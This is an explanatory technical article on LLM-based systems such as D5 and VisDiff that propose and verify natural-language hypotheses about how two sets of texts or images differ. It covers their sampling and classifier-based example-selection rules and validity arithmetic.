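# Choosing which examples a language model sees when it describes how two sets of texts differ

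## How these systems work and why the choice of examples matters

People with two large collections of text often want to know how they differ. A doctor may want to compare thousands of patients' reports on drug A with thousands on drug B, and a software company may want to compare the replies of last year's chatbot with those of this year's. Reading everything takes too long, and comparing word counts finds changes in vocabulary but misses much of what a reader would notice, such as a shift in tone or a new kind of complaint. Since 2022, researchers have built systems that use a language model to read the texts. A language model is a program, such as GPT-4, that takes in text (the prompt) and writes a reply.

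Such a system takes two sets of texts, A and B, and returns a few hypotheses, which are short statements that are true more often of texts in A than of texts in B. For the drug reports, one hypothesis might be "mentions feelings of paranoia". Each hypothesis has to be true or false of a single text because the system checks it against one text at a time. A hypothesis can therefore be "includes slang" but not "is more likely to include slang", which describes a whole collection.

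### A proposer and a verifier

These systems work in two steps. First, a language model called the proposer reads a few texts from A and a few from B in a single prompt and lists candidate hypotheses. Then a second model, the verifier (some papers say validator or ranker), checks each candidate on many more texts from both sets. The system ranks the candidates by how well they separate A from B and returns the top ones. Before either step, a selection rule picks the few texts that the proposer will read. Some papers describe this rule in at most one sentence.

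In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) introduced the design that later systems followed. Their proposer was GPT-3, further trained on 302 hypotheses with matching example texts. Their verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that read one text from each set and judged which fitted the hypothesis better. They tested the system on 54 pairs of text sets that people had already described. In 76% of cases, one of its top five hypotheses matched the human description or came close, compared with 7% for a smaller GPT-3 with neither the extra training nor the verifier.

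A description of how two sets of texts differ can be true but useless to the person who asked for it. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore included the user's goal in the prompt, for instance "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B". They used the name D5 for both the task and the system they built for it. With the goal in the prompt, 79% of the proposer's hypotheses were directly relevant, compared with 52% without it.

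*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same design to pictures in a system called VisDiff. One model captions each sampled picture, and GPT-4 compares the captions to propose hypotheses, so the proposing step still compares texts. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a phrase, then ranks the hypotheses over all the pictures in both sets.

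These systems use two steps because the sets are too big for one prompt. The collections that Zhong and colleagues gathered for D5 hold about 17,000 texts each. Models have grown a great deal since then, but Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, still call it infeasible to compare large datasets directly in a model that reads pictures and text. They also tested a one-step version, in which one model looked at 100 pictures from each set and both proposed and ranked the differences in a single pass. On pictures from a web search, its top answer scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for the two-step system. The gap was wider on driving footage that CLIP had sorted into sets (0.49 against 0.64) and small on sets that human labels had sorted cleanly (0.53 against 0.56). Truetsch and colleagues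 attribute the larger gaps to messy sets, where many pictures fit neither description and checking the whole of both sets helps.

### Validity

The usual measure of a hypothesis h is its validity:

V(h) = (share of A for which h is true) − (share of B for which h is true)

Validity is 1 when h is true of every text in A and of none in B, 0 when h is equally common in both, and negative when h is more common in B than in A. To allow for doubt about individual texts, D5 has three crowdworkers rate how certain they are that h is true of a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Validity is then the average rating in A minus the average rating in B.

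In their earlier paper Zhong and colleagues used a measure that looks different. Draw one text at random from A and one from B, hide where they came from, and guess that the text which fits h better is the one from A. The share of correct guesses is the hypothesis's classification accuracy. If h is simply true or false of each text, this turns out to be validity on another scale. Write a for the share of A where h is true and b for the share of B. A random pair can then come out in one of these ways:

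- h is true of the text from A only, with probability a(1 − b), and the guess is right.
- h is true of the text from B only, with probability b(1 − a), and the guess is wrong.
- h is true of both texts or of neither, with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and the pair is a tie, which counts half.

Adding up the credit gives

accuracy = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]
= a − ab + ½(1 − a − b + 2ab)
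= ½(1 + a − b)
= (1 + V)/2

So an accuracy of 0.5 means a validity of 0, and an accuracy of 0.7 means a validity of 0.4. The 2022 verifier also gives ties half credit in practice. The system runs it on the same question twice, swapping the order of the two texts the second time, and each run outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The system then subtracts the second output from the first, adds one and halves the result, so a pair scores ½ when both outputs match.

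The same conversion helps with VisDiff. CLIP scores each picture on a continuous scale, so Dunlap and colleagues rank hypotheses by AUROC, the probability that a random picture from A scores higher than a random picture from B. AUROC is the same pairwise comparison as before, and it also equals (1 + V)/2 when the score is yes or no.

Differences in real collections tend to be small on this scale. Reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself, a hypothesis with a validity of 0.16 according to crowdworkers' ratings. The five real findings that the D5 paper describes at length have validities between 0.08 and 0.16. Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians filmed in Singapore and in Boston. One of the differences they could confirm from outside evidence, "people in construction zones", had an AUROC below 0.55, which for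 a yes-or-no hypothesis would correspond to a validity below 0.1. A property like this is missing from many texts in A, present in many texts in B, or both, so a proposer that sees only a handful of texts can easily miss it.

### What a verifier cannot do

Verifiers improve accuracy. Zhong and colleagues built 300 test problems with known answers for D5. With GPT-4 as the proposer and the goal in the prompt, the verifier raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. On VisDiff's hardest test pairs, the ranker raised the score of the top hypothesis from 0.54 to 0.61, and the score of the best of the top five from 0.68 to 0.80. Truetsch and colleagues tested their single-pass shortcut on two sets of pictures that they had shuffled together until no statistical difference remained. In 35% of cases the model still named the original difference, apparently because it mistook two clusters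 of pictures for the two sets. In a real application, that answer would be a false alarm. The two-step system mostly avoids this error because its ranker averages over each set and detects no difference.

But the verifier can only reject bad hypotheses or move good ones up the ranking, for example from ninth place to first. It cannot add a hypothesis that the proposer never generated, however many texts it checks. Zhong and colleagues noted in 2022 that their proposer worked from five texts per set and lost information about the rest, while their verifier did not have this limit.

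The problem is clearest with rare properties. Truetsch and colleagues diluted their two sets by adding pictures from a third to both, and accuracy held steady until about half the pictures were additions, then fell fast. No method they tried could reliably describe very rare differences. Their results do not show how much of the fall is due to the proposer rather than the ranker, but in the rarest cases the proposer is probably at fault because it sees too few pictures. It looks at 60 from each set over a whole run. In nuImages, a large collection of driving pictures, 42 of the 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances. If the 60 pictures from one set were random vehicles from nuImages, the proposer would see an ambulance in about one run out of 300.

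The results also don't show when a method has missed a difference. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods for finding how one chatbot's replies differ from another's. They concede that their evaluation covers only the hypotheses a method found and cannot show which true differences it missed. One of their tests did have a known answer, because the model had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this assumption, but a better choice of texts would not have helped, because none of the replies in the test collection stated it.

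The choice of examples matters least for differences that the user could have predicted, which are seldom the reason for running the system. A proposer can guess these differences without seeing the data. If it knows that A holds bad airline reviews and B holds good ones, it can suggest "contains more negative language" without reading a single review. A prompt that states the user's goal invites such guesses. The D5 paper gives them the lowest mark for novelty, and gives the highest mark to something like "mentions a language barrier with the crew members", which hardly anyone would think of before seeing the data.

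### Why the first system did not rely on random draws alone

Zhong and colleagues selected texts for two reasons. One was that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left room for five texts from each set.

The other problem was that the two sets usually overlap, so even the best hypothesis may be false of many texts in A. If it is true of half of them, five random texts from A will include, on average, two or three that lack the property that distinguishes A, and the prompt doesn't indicate which ones. Zhong and colleagues dealt with this by training a classifier to pick out the most typical texts of each set.

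Window size is a weaker reason than it was for showing a model only a few examples. By 2023 D5 could fit up to 25 texts per set into a prompt, and the 2026 shortcut used 100 pictures per set. Many proposers still receive about 20 examples from each side. That is the usual number in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for finding unplanned changes in a model's behaviour after further training or editing. Dunlap and colleagues found with VisDiff that a longer prompt can make the results worse.

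Overlap, by contrast, comes from the two sets themselves, so a larger window does not remove it. A random sample ten times as large contains, on average, the same proportion of texts that lack the property. The proportions vary less from sample to sample when the samples are larger, but the proposer then has to detect a difference between two rates across hundreds of texts, and the two-step design leaves that kind of counting to the verifier.

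### An invented example

The following example uses made-up numbers and illustrates every selection rule. A company runs two customer-service chatbots, A and B, and has kept 1,000 replies from each. The two sets of replies differ as follows.

| Property of a reply | Set A | Set B | Validity | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a bulleted list | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Apologises to the customer | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
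| Is about billing | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| States an invented refund rule | 2% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Lists, apologies and billing are independent of one another within each set. For example, a billing reply from chatbot A is as likely to contain a list as any other reply from A. So 420 replies in A are about billing and contain a list (60% of 700), compared with 60 in B (20% of 300).

Billing is a confounder, meaning a difference that comes from how the company collected the replies rather than from what it wants to study. Chatbot A's customers asked about billing more often. Ranking by validity does not remove this difference, because it is real and scores 0.40, the same as the bulleted lists. Pope and colleagues avoid the problem by giving both models the same prompts, so the questions cannot account for differences in the answers. A company cannot do this if it has only its customer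 logs.

The company would most want to hear about the invented refund rules. Each set has 100 replies about refunds, all within billing. The chatbot states a rule that the company does not have in 20 of A's refund replies and in none of B's. Suppose the proposer and the verifier both have the company's real refund policy in their prompts, so they can recognise an invented rule. An accurate verifier that read all 2,000 replies would count 20 cases against none, which is enough to pass D5's significance test (a p-value of at most 0.001). But the hypothesis has a validity of only 0.02 over the whole sets, and 980 of A's 1,000 replies contain no evidence of it for the proposer to find. Among the refund replies alone, its validity is 0.20.

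## Random samples: how many texts and how many rounds

The simplest selection rule is to draw texts at random from each set. It needs no classifier or embeddings, and it is the baseline that any more complex rule has to beat. Apart from chance variation, a random sample has the same make-up as its set, so it is easy to work out what the proposer will see.

### What 20 texts per set show

Suppose the company with the two chatbots draws 20 replies at random from each set. On average, the proposer's prompt then contains these numbers of replies:

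| Property of a reply | Among 20 from A | Among 20 from B |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a bulleted list | 12 | 4 |
| Apologises to the customer | 6 | 2 |
| Is about billing | 14 | 6 |
| States an invented refund rule | 0.4 | 0 |

The proposer should detect the lists easily, and billing just as easily, because the difference in billing is also eight replies. Random sampling doesn't protect against a confounder, since any imbalance between the two sets carries over into the prompt.

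The difference in apologies is less certain to show up in a sample. On average, A's 20 replies contain four more apologies than B's, but in about 7% of draws they contain no more than B's.

The invented refund rules are much harder to detect. Only 2% of A's replies contain one, so a random sample of 20 has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of including at least one and only a 6% chance of including two or more. If just one appears, the proposer may overlook it, because it looks like the many other details that happen to occur once.

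### More rounds or longer prompts

A system can show the proposer more texts by putting more into a single prompt, or by running several rounds, each with a fresh random sample, and pooling the hypotheses.

For a rare property, the total number of texts matters most. Three rounds of 20 replies per set raise the chance of drawing an invented refund rule to 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, about 70%, and eight rounds raise it to 96%. A single prompt with 60 replies per set also gives 70%. But in a short prompt, the reply with the invented rule appears with 19 other replies from A instead of 59, and each round produces a new list of hypotheses, which leaves more room for a minor one. The long prompt is more likely to contain two cases together, with a 34% chance compared with 17% that any of the three short prompts does. This would help if the proposer leaves out anything that appears only once.

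Weak but common properties need longer prompts. A property that occurs in 30% of A and 20% of B has a validity of 0.10, about the size of the real findings in the D5 paper. With 20 texts per set, it appears on average in 6 texts from A and 4 from B. But a property that occurs in 25% of both sets also appears in at least two more texts from A than from B in 29% of draws, so the prompt contains many accidental differences of the same size. With 100 texts per set, the averages for the real difference are 30 and 20, and the property that is equally common in both sets favors A by ten or more texts in only about 6% of draws.

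Extra rounds are a poor substitute for larger samples here because the proposer starts each round without the counts from earlier ones. In five rounds of 20, it sees five separate small differences, such as 6 against 4, and can't add them up. The verifier will later discard differences that arose by chance, but it can only test the true difference if the proposer has listed it.

Most of the experiments so far suggest that a proposer makes less use of each text when it is given 200 texts than when it is given 40, but the reasoning above assumes that it uses each text equally well in both cases.

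### VisDiff's tests of sample size

Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, a test collection of 187 pairs of picture sets, to measure how often VisDiff finds a known difference. For 150 of the pairs, GPT-4 wrote pairs of short phrases at three levels of difficulty, 50 at each level, and the researchers took the top 100 pictures from a Bing search for each phrase. One easy pair compares dogs with cats, both playing in a park. A medium pair compares SUVs with sedans, both on a road, and a hard pair compares people practising yoga with people meditating, both in the mountains. The other 37 pairs have 500 pictures per set and compare ordinary photographs with pictures of the same kinds of object in a different style or setting, such as cartoons, embroidery or scenes at dusk.

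GPT-4 also marks the answers, giving a hypothesis 1 if it matches the known difference, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. On 200 hypotheses, its marks had a correlation of 0.80 with the average mark of four people. Dunlap and colleagues then had people look at the picture sets. They agreed that 96% of the known differences were correct, but had written the same difference on their own in only 76% of cases, which indicates how hard the task is for a person.

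VisDiff draws 20 random pictures per set in each round and asks for ten hypotheses. It runs three rounds, so the ranker receives up to 30 candidates. The top-ranked hypothesis scored 0.88 on the easy pairs, 0.75 on the medium pairs and 0.61 on the hard ones. The best of the top five scored 0.99, 0.86 and 0.80.

Dunlap and colleagues chose these settings after varying them on the 50 hard pairs. More rounds usually gave better results, but the gains flattened after three. More captions per prompt helped up to 20 per set, after which accuracy fell. They suggest that it fell because information gets lost in the middle of a long prompt.

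That explanation is doubtful, because the prompts were not long. The captions average 41 characters, so 20 from each of the two sets come to about 1,600 characters, or roughly 300 words. Twice as many would still fit on two printed pages. The researchers also tried a captioning model whose captions were almost ten times as long. The top-ranked score dropped from 0.61 to 0.51 on the hard pairs, but it barely changed on the easy and medium pairs, and it rose from 0.78 to 0.84 on the 37 pairs of changed photographs. The number of separate items may have mattered more than the amount of text.

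A sample of 20 also won't necessarily be right for every problem. In VisDiffBench, the description fits nearly every picture in A and almost none in B. With 20 pictures from each set, the model sees about 20 that fit from A and about none from B, so a larger sample adds little. By the arithmetic above, longer prompts should help when the description fits 30% of one set and 20% of the other, but VisDiff's test of sample size had no such pairs. Each set also has only 100 pictures, so three rounds cover about half of it. They would cover a much smaller share of a large collection.

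### What happens when the sets overlap

In one experiment that comes closer to real collections, Dunlap and colleagues swapped some of the pictures between A and B in the 50 hard pairs. They label the amount of swapping by purity, which runs from 100%, where they swapped nothing, to 0%, where they swapped half of each set, so that A and B had the same mix and there was no difference to find.

Purity is closely related to validity. If the original description fits all of A and none of B, then at purity p it fits a share (1 + p)/2 of A and (1 − p)/2 of B after the swap. Subtracting one from the other gives

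V = (1 + p)/2 − (1 − p)/2 = p

At 40% purity, the researchers have swapped 30% of the pictures, so the description fits 70% of A and 30% of B. In random samples of 20 pictures from each set, it fits 14 from A and 6 from B on average, the same as billing in the chatbot example. In these runs, VisDiff's top-ranked hypothesis scored 63% at full purity and 49% at 40% purity. At 0% purity it scored close to zero, as it should, because VisDiff discards hypotheses whose scores do not differ significantly between the sets.

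Dunlap and colleagues call this a modest reduction and take it as a sign of robustness, which seems fair for a validity of 0.40. But the real findings in the D5 paper are far weaker, with a purity of about 10%. At that level, the expected count is 11 against 9, and A's sample has no lead in about a third of draws. When Truetsch and colleagues ran the same kind of test with newer models, accuracy was fairly stable down to a purity of about 50% and then fell towards zero. Most of the differences a user would want to learn about have a purity below 50%.

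Swapping also tests only one kind of weakness. The property stays common in both sets, so the proposer always sees plenty of examples and has to judge which set has more. When a property is rare, almost none of the texts the proposer reads have it, and the dilution test that Truetsch and colleagues ran measures that case better.

### The same settings on driving pictures

Truetsch and colleagues kept VisDiff's settings of 20 random pictures per set, ten hypotheses and three rounds, but replaced its models. Their proposer was Qwen3-VL-30B, an openly available model that can read many pictures in one prompt. Each picture is cropped from a street scene around a single object, such as a pedestrian or a truck, which is marked with a red box. This keeps the focus on the object the user is asking about rather than on other traffic in the scene.

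Their test collection has 320 pairs of sets. They took 180 pairs from a web search, made 60 by sorting driving footage by its human labels, and made 80 more by sorting with CLIP. The labelled sets range from 10 to 8,000 pictures and include differences that are hard even for people to see, such as the difference between a parked car and a stopped car with its driver inside.

The table compares several ways of using the random sample. For each, it gives the best score among the top five hypotheses, which depends less on exact ranking than the score of the top-ranked hypothesis does.

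| What the proposer receives | Web search | Human labels | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pictures per set, three rounds | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Captions of 20 pictures per set, three rounds | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| The difference between the two samples' average embeddings, three rounds | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 100 pictures per set, one prompt, no separate ranker | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Averaging the sample into one embedding per set did badly. The proposer then gets a blend of all 20 pictures instead of the individual examples. Giving it the pictures or their captions worked about equally well.

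The last row shows the single-pass shortcut, the closest thing to a direct test of a longer prompt. The proposer saw 100 pictures per set at once, more than the 60 that the three-round methods draw in total. It still scored lower on all three kinds of set than the three-round method that also reads the pictures directly, and its accuracy fell much faster when Truetsch and colleagues diluted the sets. But only the three-round methods had a separate ranker, so the experiment can't separate the ranker's effect from that of prompt length. A fair test would send the hypotheses from both approaches to the same ranker.

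Their comparison of pedestrians in Singapore and Boston also shows that repeated random draws can produce repetitive hypotheses. They could support all of the top eight hypotheses with labels or outside evidence, but five concerned construction work. Each new sample contains the most conspicuous difference again, so the proposer reports it again, and some of the hypotheses from extra rounds only reword earlier ones.

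### Whether newer models can use hundreds of texts

VisDiff's limit of 20 captions comes from GPT-4 in 2023. Later models accept far longer prompts, so the limit might no longer apply. Studies from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence on this, but most test related skills and do not ask a model to describe how two sets differ.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar task. It fills prompts with short texts, such as text messages, headlines and reviews, and tests models on questions about the whole collection. A model might have to say which label is most common, or compare two sets by saying how the mix of labels changed after a certain date. As the prompts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 91 to 62 out of 100 and GPT-5's fell from 86 to 46. Text messages in this test average 57 tokens each, so those lengths correspond to about 135 messages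 and more than 2,000.

The main difficulty was keeping track of the totals. The models could label individual texts well enough, and scores rose by only 1 to 11 points when Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to every text. This is less of a problem for a proposer, because the verifier does the exact counting. But the proposer still has to detect that something is more frequent on one side, and when the difference is weak, it has to judge totals to do so.

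Some points were lost because the models gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit before answering on 45% of the questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them and often responded that the task was impossible. A system can detect a missing answer and try again with fewer texts, but it can't detect when a proposer has only skimmed the texts.

More recent models have similar trouble learning a pattern from many examples. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. In one task, the model reads how an invented conference official ranked earlier papers, then ranks new papers as that official would. Most models failed to make use of additional examples, even though these contain more information and should raise scores. Strong models' scores rose somewhat at moderate input lengths and then fell.

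In one of their failures, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to predict market movements from a prompt of 128,000 tokens. It noticed that the answer in two examples was the last number in the data, treated this as the rule and ignored the rest of the input. A proposer could likewise settle on a hypothesis after the first few texts, and it would then gain nothing from the hundreds that follow.

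Models can also rely on what they learned in training and ignore the examples. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), models infer a grammatical feature of a language from pairs of translated sentences. GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well with only the language's name as with sentence pairs, and no number of pairs improved its accuracy by more than about one point. A Qwen model got worse between 128 and 1,024 pairs, almost entirely because it stopped giving usable answers. Similarly, if the user's goal in a set-comparison prompt lets the proposer guess the answer, adding more samples may change very little.

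Studies disagree somewhat about whether performance falls because of the number of texts or their total length. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports an experiment that used meaningless sentences to lengthen each item in a prompt from about 136 tokens to 326. Success rates hardly changed when the number of items was held constant, so the number of items seems to matter more. But *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 14% to 85% across five models as the input grew, even when the models could find everything relevant and even when the extra text was only blank space. Both findings can be true, since the first experiment lengthened its items only moderately. For VisDiff's short captions, the number of texts is the likelier problem,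 while long documents such as patient reports could suffer from both.

These results give little reason to fill a long prompt just because the model accepts it, but they do not show that 20 is still the best number. The best number may well be higher for a strong model in 2026, especially when the texts are short and the difference is weak. The only way to find out is to test different numbers on sets with a known difference of about the expected size.

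### The order of the texts

Random drawing also sets the order in which the proposer reads the texts, and the order can change what it finds. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) mixed 990 ordinary texts with ten invented ones that contained planted patterns, such as Croatian writing full of emojis. They gave a language model all 1,000 texts in one prompt and asked it to name features that tend to occur together. They then shuffled the texts ten times and repeated the request. The model found the planted patterns in some orders and missed them in others, even with its settings fixed to remove randomness from its answers.

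The task concerned patterns within one set, so it is indirect evidence about comparing two. But the planted texts made up 1% of the collection, about as rare as the invented refund rules, and all of them were in the prompt. So showing the proposer all of A and B would not guarantee that it notices a rare property, and a second round can be useful even with the same texts if the system reshuffles them.

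Kempf and colleagues avoid the long prompt. In one of the two methods they compare, a language model reads one pair of replies at a time, one from each chatbot, and notes how they differ, repeating this for 1,000 user prompts. The system then groups similar notes and summarises each group as one hypothesis, so the model doesn't have to combine evidence across a long prompt, which models do badly. In a test with a chatbot trained on risky financial advice, the method found that the chatbot gives unethical or harmful advice, although this showed in only 3.4% of the pairs later used for checking. A random sample of 20 pairs would have had a 50% chance of containing no such case. The method needs about 1,000 model calls, compared with three for VisDiff's proposer, and it requires replies that can be paired.

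## Texts that a classifier is surest about

Random samples from overlapping sets can make the difference hard for the proposer to identify, so the first system trained a classifier to tell the sets apart and chose examples it classified with high confidence. *Summarizing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the paper that introduced the two-step design, calls these texts "representative". They represent the difference between the sets, so they are often unusual within their own set.

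### The procedure

The classifier is RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019 that can learn to sort texts into classes. The system works through these steps:

1. Train RoBERTa-Large on texts from both sets, so that it predicts from the text alone whether it comes from A or B.
2. Rank the texts of A by the classifier's confidence that they come from A, and the texts of B by its confidence that they come from B.
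3. Form three pools for each set: the top 5% of the ranking, the top 20%, and all the texts.
4. At each level, draw five texts per set at random from the pools and put them in a prompt. Repeat this ten times.
5. Have the proposer complete each prompt twice.

Ten draws at each of three levels, with two completions per draw, give 60 hypotheses. The verifier scores each one on 400 random pairs of texts from the full sets, not the pools, so the texts that the classifier was surest about get no extra weight. The system returns the five hypotheses with the highest scores.

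The rule also suits this proposer. Its prompt ends with "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", so the completion should be true of every example in group 1. In the proposer's extra training, all five texts on one side fitted the hypothesis and none on the other side did. Random draws from overlapping sets rarely split this cleanly. If a property occurs in 60% of A and 20% of B, five random texts from each set split perfectly in only 2.5% of draws (0.6⁵ × 0.8⁵). Zhong and colleagues don't mention this reason, and it applies less to general-purpose models without that training.

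### Why the system uses three levels

In the example of the two chatbots, suppose the classifier has learned about lists, apologies and billing, and weighs them correctly. In A, 126 of the 1,000 replies have all three (60% × 30% × 70%), compared with 6 in B. The classifier therefore assigns such a reply about a 95% probability of coming from A (126 out of 132). No other combination gets more than 85%. The top 5% of A is 50 replies, so every one of them is about billing, contains a list and apologises. The top 5% of B comes entirely from the 504 replies that have none of the three properties.

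| Property of a reply | Top 5% (A / B) | Top 20% (A / B) | All texts (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a bulleted list | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 60% / 20% |
| Apologises to the customer | 100% / 0% | 63% / 0% | 30% / 10% |
| Is about billing | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 70% / 30% |

Choosing the texts the classifier is surest about makes the most difference for apologies. When five replies are drawn at random from each set, A's sample contains no more apologies than B's in about a third of draws. When the replies come from the 5% the classifier is surest about, all five of A's are apologies and none of B's are, in every draw.

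But at the sharpest level, the proposer can't see how common each property is. Apologies have half the validity of lists, and billing is a confounder, yet all three seem to separate A from B equally well. They also appear together in every reply shown from A, although they are independent in the full set. The proposer might therefore combine them into "apologises for a billing problem and lists the steps to fix it". This description is true of 12.6% of A and 0.6% of B, so its validity is 0.12, which is lower than the validity of any of the three properties alone.

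Zhong and colleagues don't explain why they use three levels, but the table suggests some reasons. In the top 20%, some replies from A have no apology, so the proposer can separate apologies from the other two properties. The lowest level is an ordinary random draw, which keeps the true proportions and still works if the classifier has learned something useless. A third of the system's hypotheses therefore come from random sampling.

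Drawing only from the sharpest level would also make the prompts more repetitive. Ten draws of five replies from a pool of 50 give about 33 different replies per set, compared with about 49 from all 1,000.

How often the invented refund rules appear in A's top pool depends on their wording. If the classifier has learned only the three common properties, about 3% of the replies in the pool contain an invented rule, hardly more than the 2% in the full set. If chatbot A states the same false rule in the same words each time, the classifier could learn those words as a sure sign of A, and all 20 cases could rise into the top 50. A draw of 20 replies from that pool would then contain eight cases on average, compared with 0.4 in a random sample from the full set. If the chatbot invents a different rule each time, the classifier cannot recognise them, because it never sees the company's refund policy.

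### D5's version and its limit on single words

D5 kept the classifier, although Zhong and colleagues write in the main text that the prompt contains "a few random samples". They describe the classifier and the three levels only in an appendix, where they argue that random samples might not be informative enough for GPT-3 to detect the differences.

D5 starts with 25 texts per set from the top 5%. It cuts each text to 256 tokens and lowers the number of texts until the prompt fits into 3,200 tokens. If every text is 256 tokens long, at most six per set fit, so with long documents D5 shows the proposer hardly more than the 2022 system did. D5 then repeats this with the top 20% and with all texts until it has 60 hypotheses.

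The appendix also adds a balancing rule. D5 builds the sample step by step, and the number of times any word appears in one set's sample must always stay less than 0.25S above its count in the other's, where S is the number of texts per set. With 25 texts per set, the limit is 6.25, so the counts can differ by at most six. The rule is meant to stop GPT-3 from proposing hypotheses like "uses the word 'hey' more often", which a simple word count would find without a language model. Using a classifier makes this problem worse, because a telltale word is easy to learn and the top pool may consist largely of texts that contain it.

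Suppose that every apology from chatbot A contains the word "sorry" once, and that B's sample never contains it. D5 can then show the proposer only six apologies among A's 25 replies, and none from B. Without the limit, all 25 would be apologies. The limit has little effect on billing because replies about it use many different words. Six replies could contain "invoice", six others "charge" and six more "refund", and the whole sample could still be about billing. The rule therefore prevents hypotheses about vocabulary but does not remove a confounding topic.

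The limit could also weaken a real difference that depends on one word, although six examples against none is still easy to see. One of D5's findings was that ABC News headlines from 2020 discuss the coronavirus more often than those from 2019, with a validity of 0.21. In a random sample of 25 headlines from each year, about five more headlines from 2020 than from 2019 would discuss it, so the limit would leave that difference roughly unchanged.

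Long texts are harder to balance. With six texts per set, the limit falls to 1.5, and ordinary words such as "the" would exceed it almost immediately if every occurrence counted. The appendix doesn't say whether D5 skips common words or counts each word only once per text. If it does neither, the rule would also make differences in length harder to find, since common words occur more often in longer texts.

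### No published test compares the rule with random draws

The main evidence for the 2022 system is its benchmark of 54 pairs of sets with known descriptions. These are classification tasks on topics such as sport, spam, irony and views on abortion. The researchers rated how well each hypothesis matched the known description, without knowing which system had written it.

| System | Exact or close match in the top five |
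|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, with extra training and verifier | 76% |
| Smaller GPT-3, with extra training and verifier | 61% |
| Smaller GPT-3, with verifier only | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, with neither | 7% |
| Hypotheses from the training list only, with verifier | 19% |

The 76% consists of 31 exact matches and 10 close ones. The top-ranked hypothesis alone was an exact match in 13 tasks and a close one in 19, together 59% of the tasks. The last row checks for memorisation. The proposer in that row could offer only the hypotheses the researchers had collected for training, so its 19% indicates the share of tasks that a ready-made list can solve.

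These comparisons vary the proposer's size, the proposer's training and the verifier, but none of them replaces the classifier's choices with randomly drawn texts. The appendices to the 2022 paper report other scores for the same systems, but they don't test selection either.

D5's 300 artificial problems can't test selection by classifier, because each set contains only ten texts, which all fit into one prompt. The top 5% would be less than one text. In the notes to D5's code, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues describe a setting that switches between the classifier and random sampling. They give no results comparing the two.

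So it is unknown how much of the 76% is due to the classifier. The 54 tasks may also be poorly suited to showing a benefit. In a classification task about sport, nearly every text in A is about sport and few in B are, so random samples already show the difference clearly. The classifier should help more with real collections, where validities are often near 0.1. A property that occurs in 30% of A and 20% of B is hard to notice in a short random sample, but a classifier that had learned the property could select a sample in which 25 texts from A have it and none from B do.

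But weak differences are also hard to learn. Of every 50 texts with this property, 30 come from A and 20 from B, so even a perfect classifier using only this property would give each of them just a 60% probability of coming from A. With few training texts, accidental patterns could easily outrank a signal this weak. The rule probably helps most when the difference is too weak to stand out in a short prompt and the sets are large enough to train a good classifier.

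A direct test would take 60 hypotheses from each level separately and pass them all to the same verifier. Zhong and colleagues have released the 54 tasks and their ratings, but not the code for the full 2022 system. D5's output file records the prompt that led to each hypothesis, so users can also check in their own runs whether the hypotheses that pass verification came from sharply selected texts or from random ones.

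### Shortcuts that the classifier learns

A classifier learns whatever separates its training texts, which may have little to do with the user's question. For example, Zhong and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, the same model that selects the examples, on text messages labelled as spam or not spam. It reached 99% accuracy on messages of the same kind. They then gave it ten messages about their own research, each with a web link, and it classified all ten as spam. When they removed the links, it classified all ten as not spam.

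This classifier would probably rank spam messages that contain links highest. The full system did report that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". This finding is useful to someone checking the collection for flaws, but less useful to someone who wants to know what spammers offer, because messages without links would hardly appear in prompts built from the top-ranked messages.

Another case shows that a shortcut can be the better answer. In a well-known collection meant to contrast subjective sentences with objective ones, the system described the subjective sentences as quotes from film reviews and the objective ones as plot summaries. Both descriptions got the lowest rating in the benchmark, but when the researchers reread the paper behind the collection, they found that its makers had taken the sentences from those sources. These were two of the six tasks, out of 54, on which the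 best system got the lowest rating.

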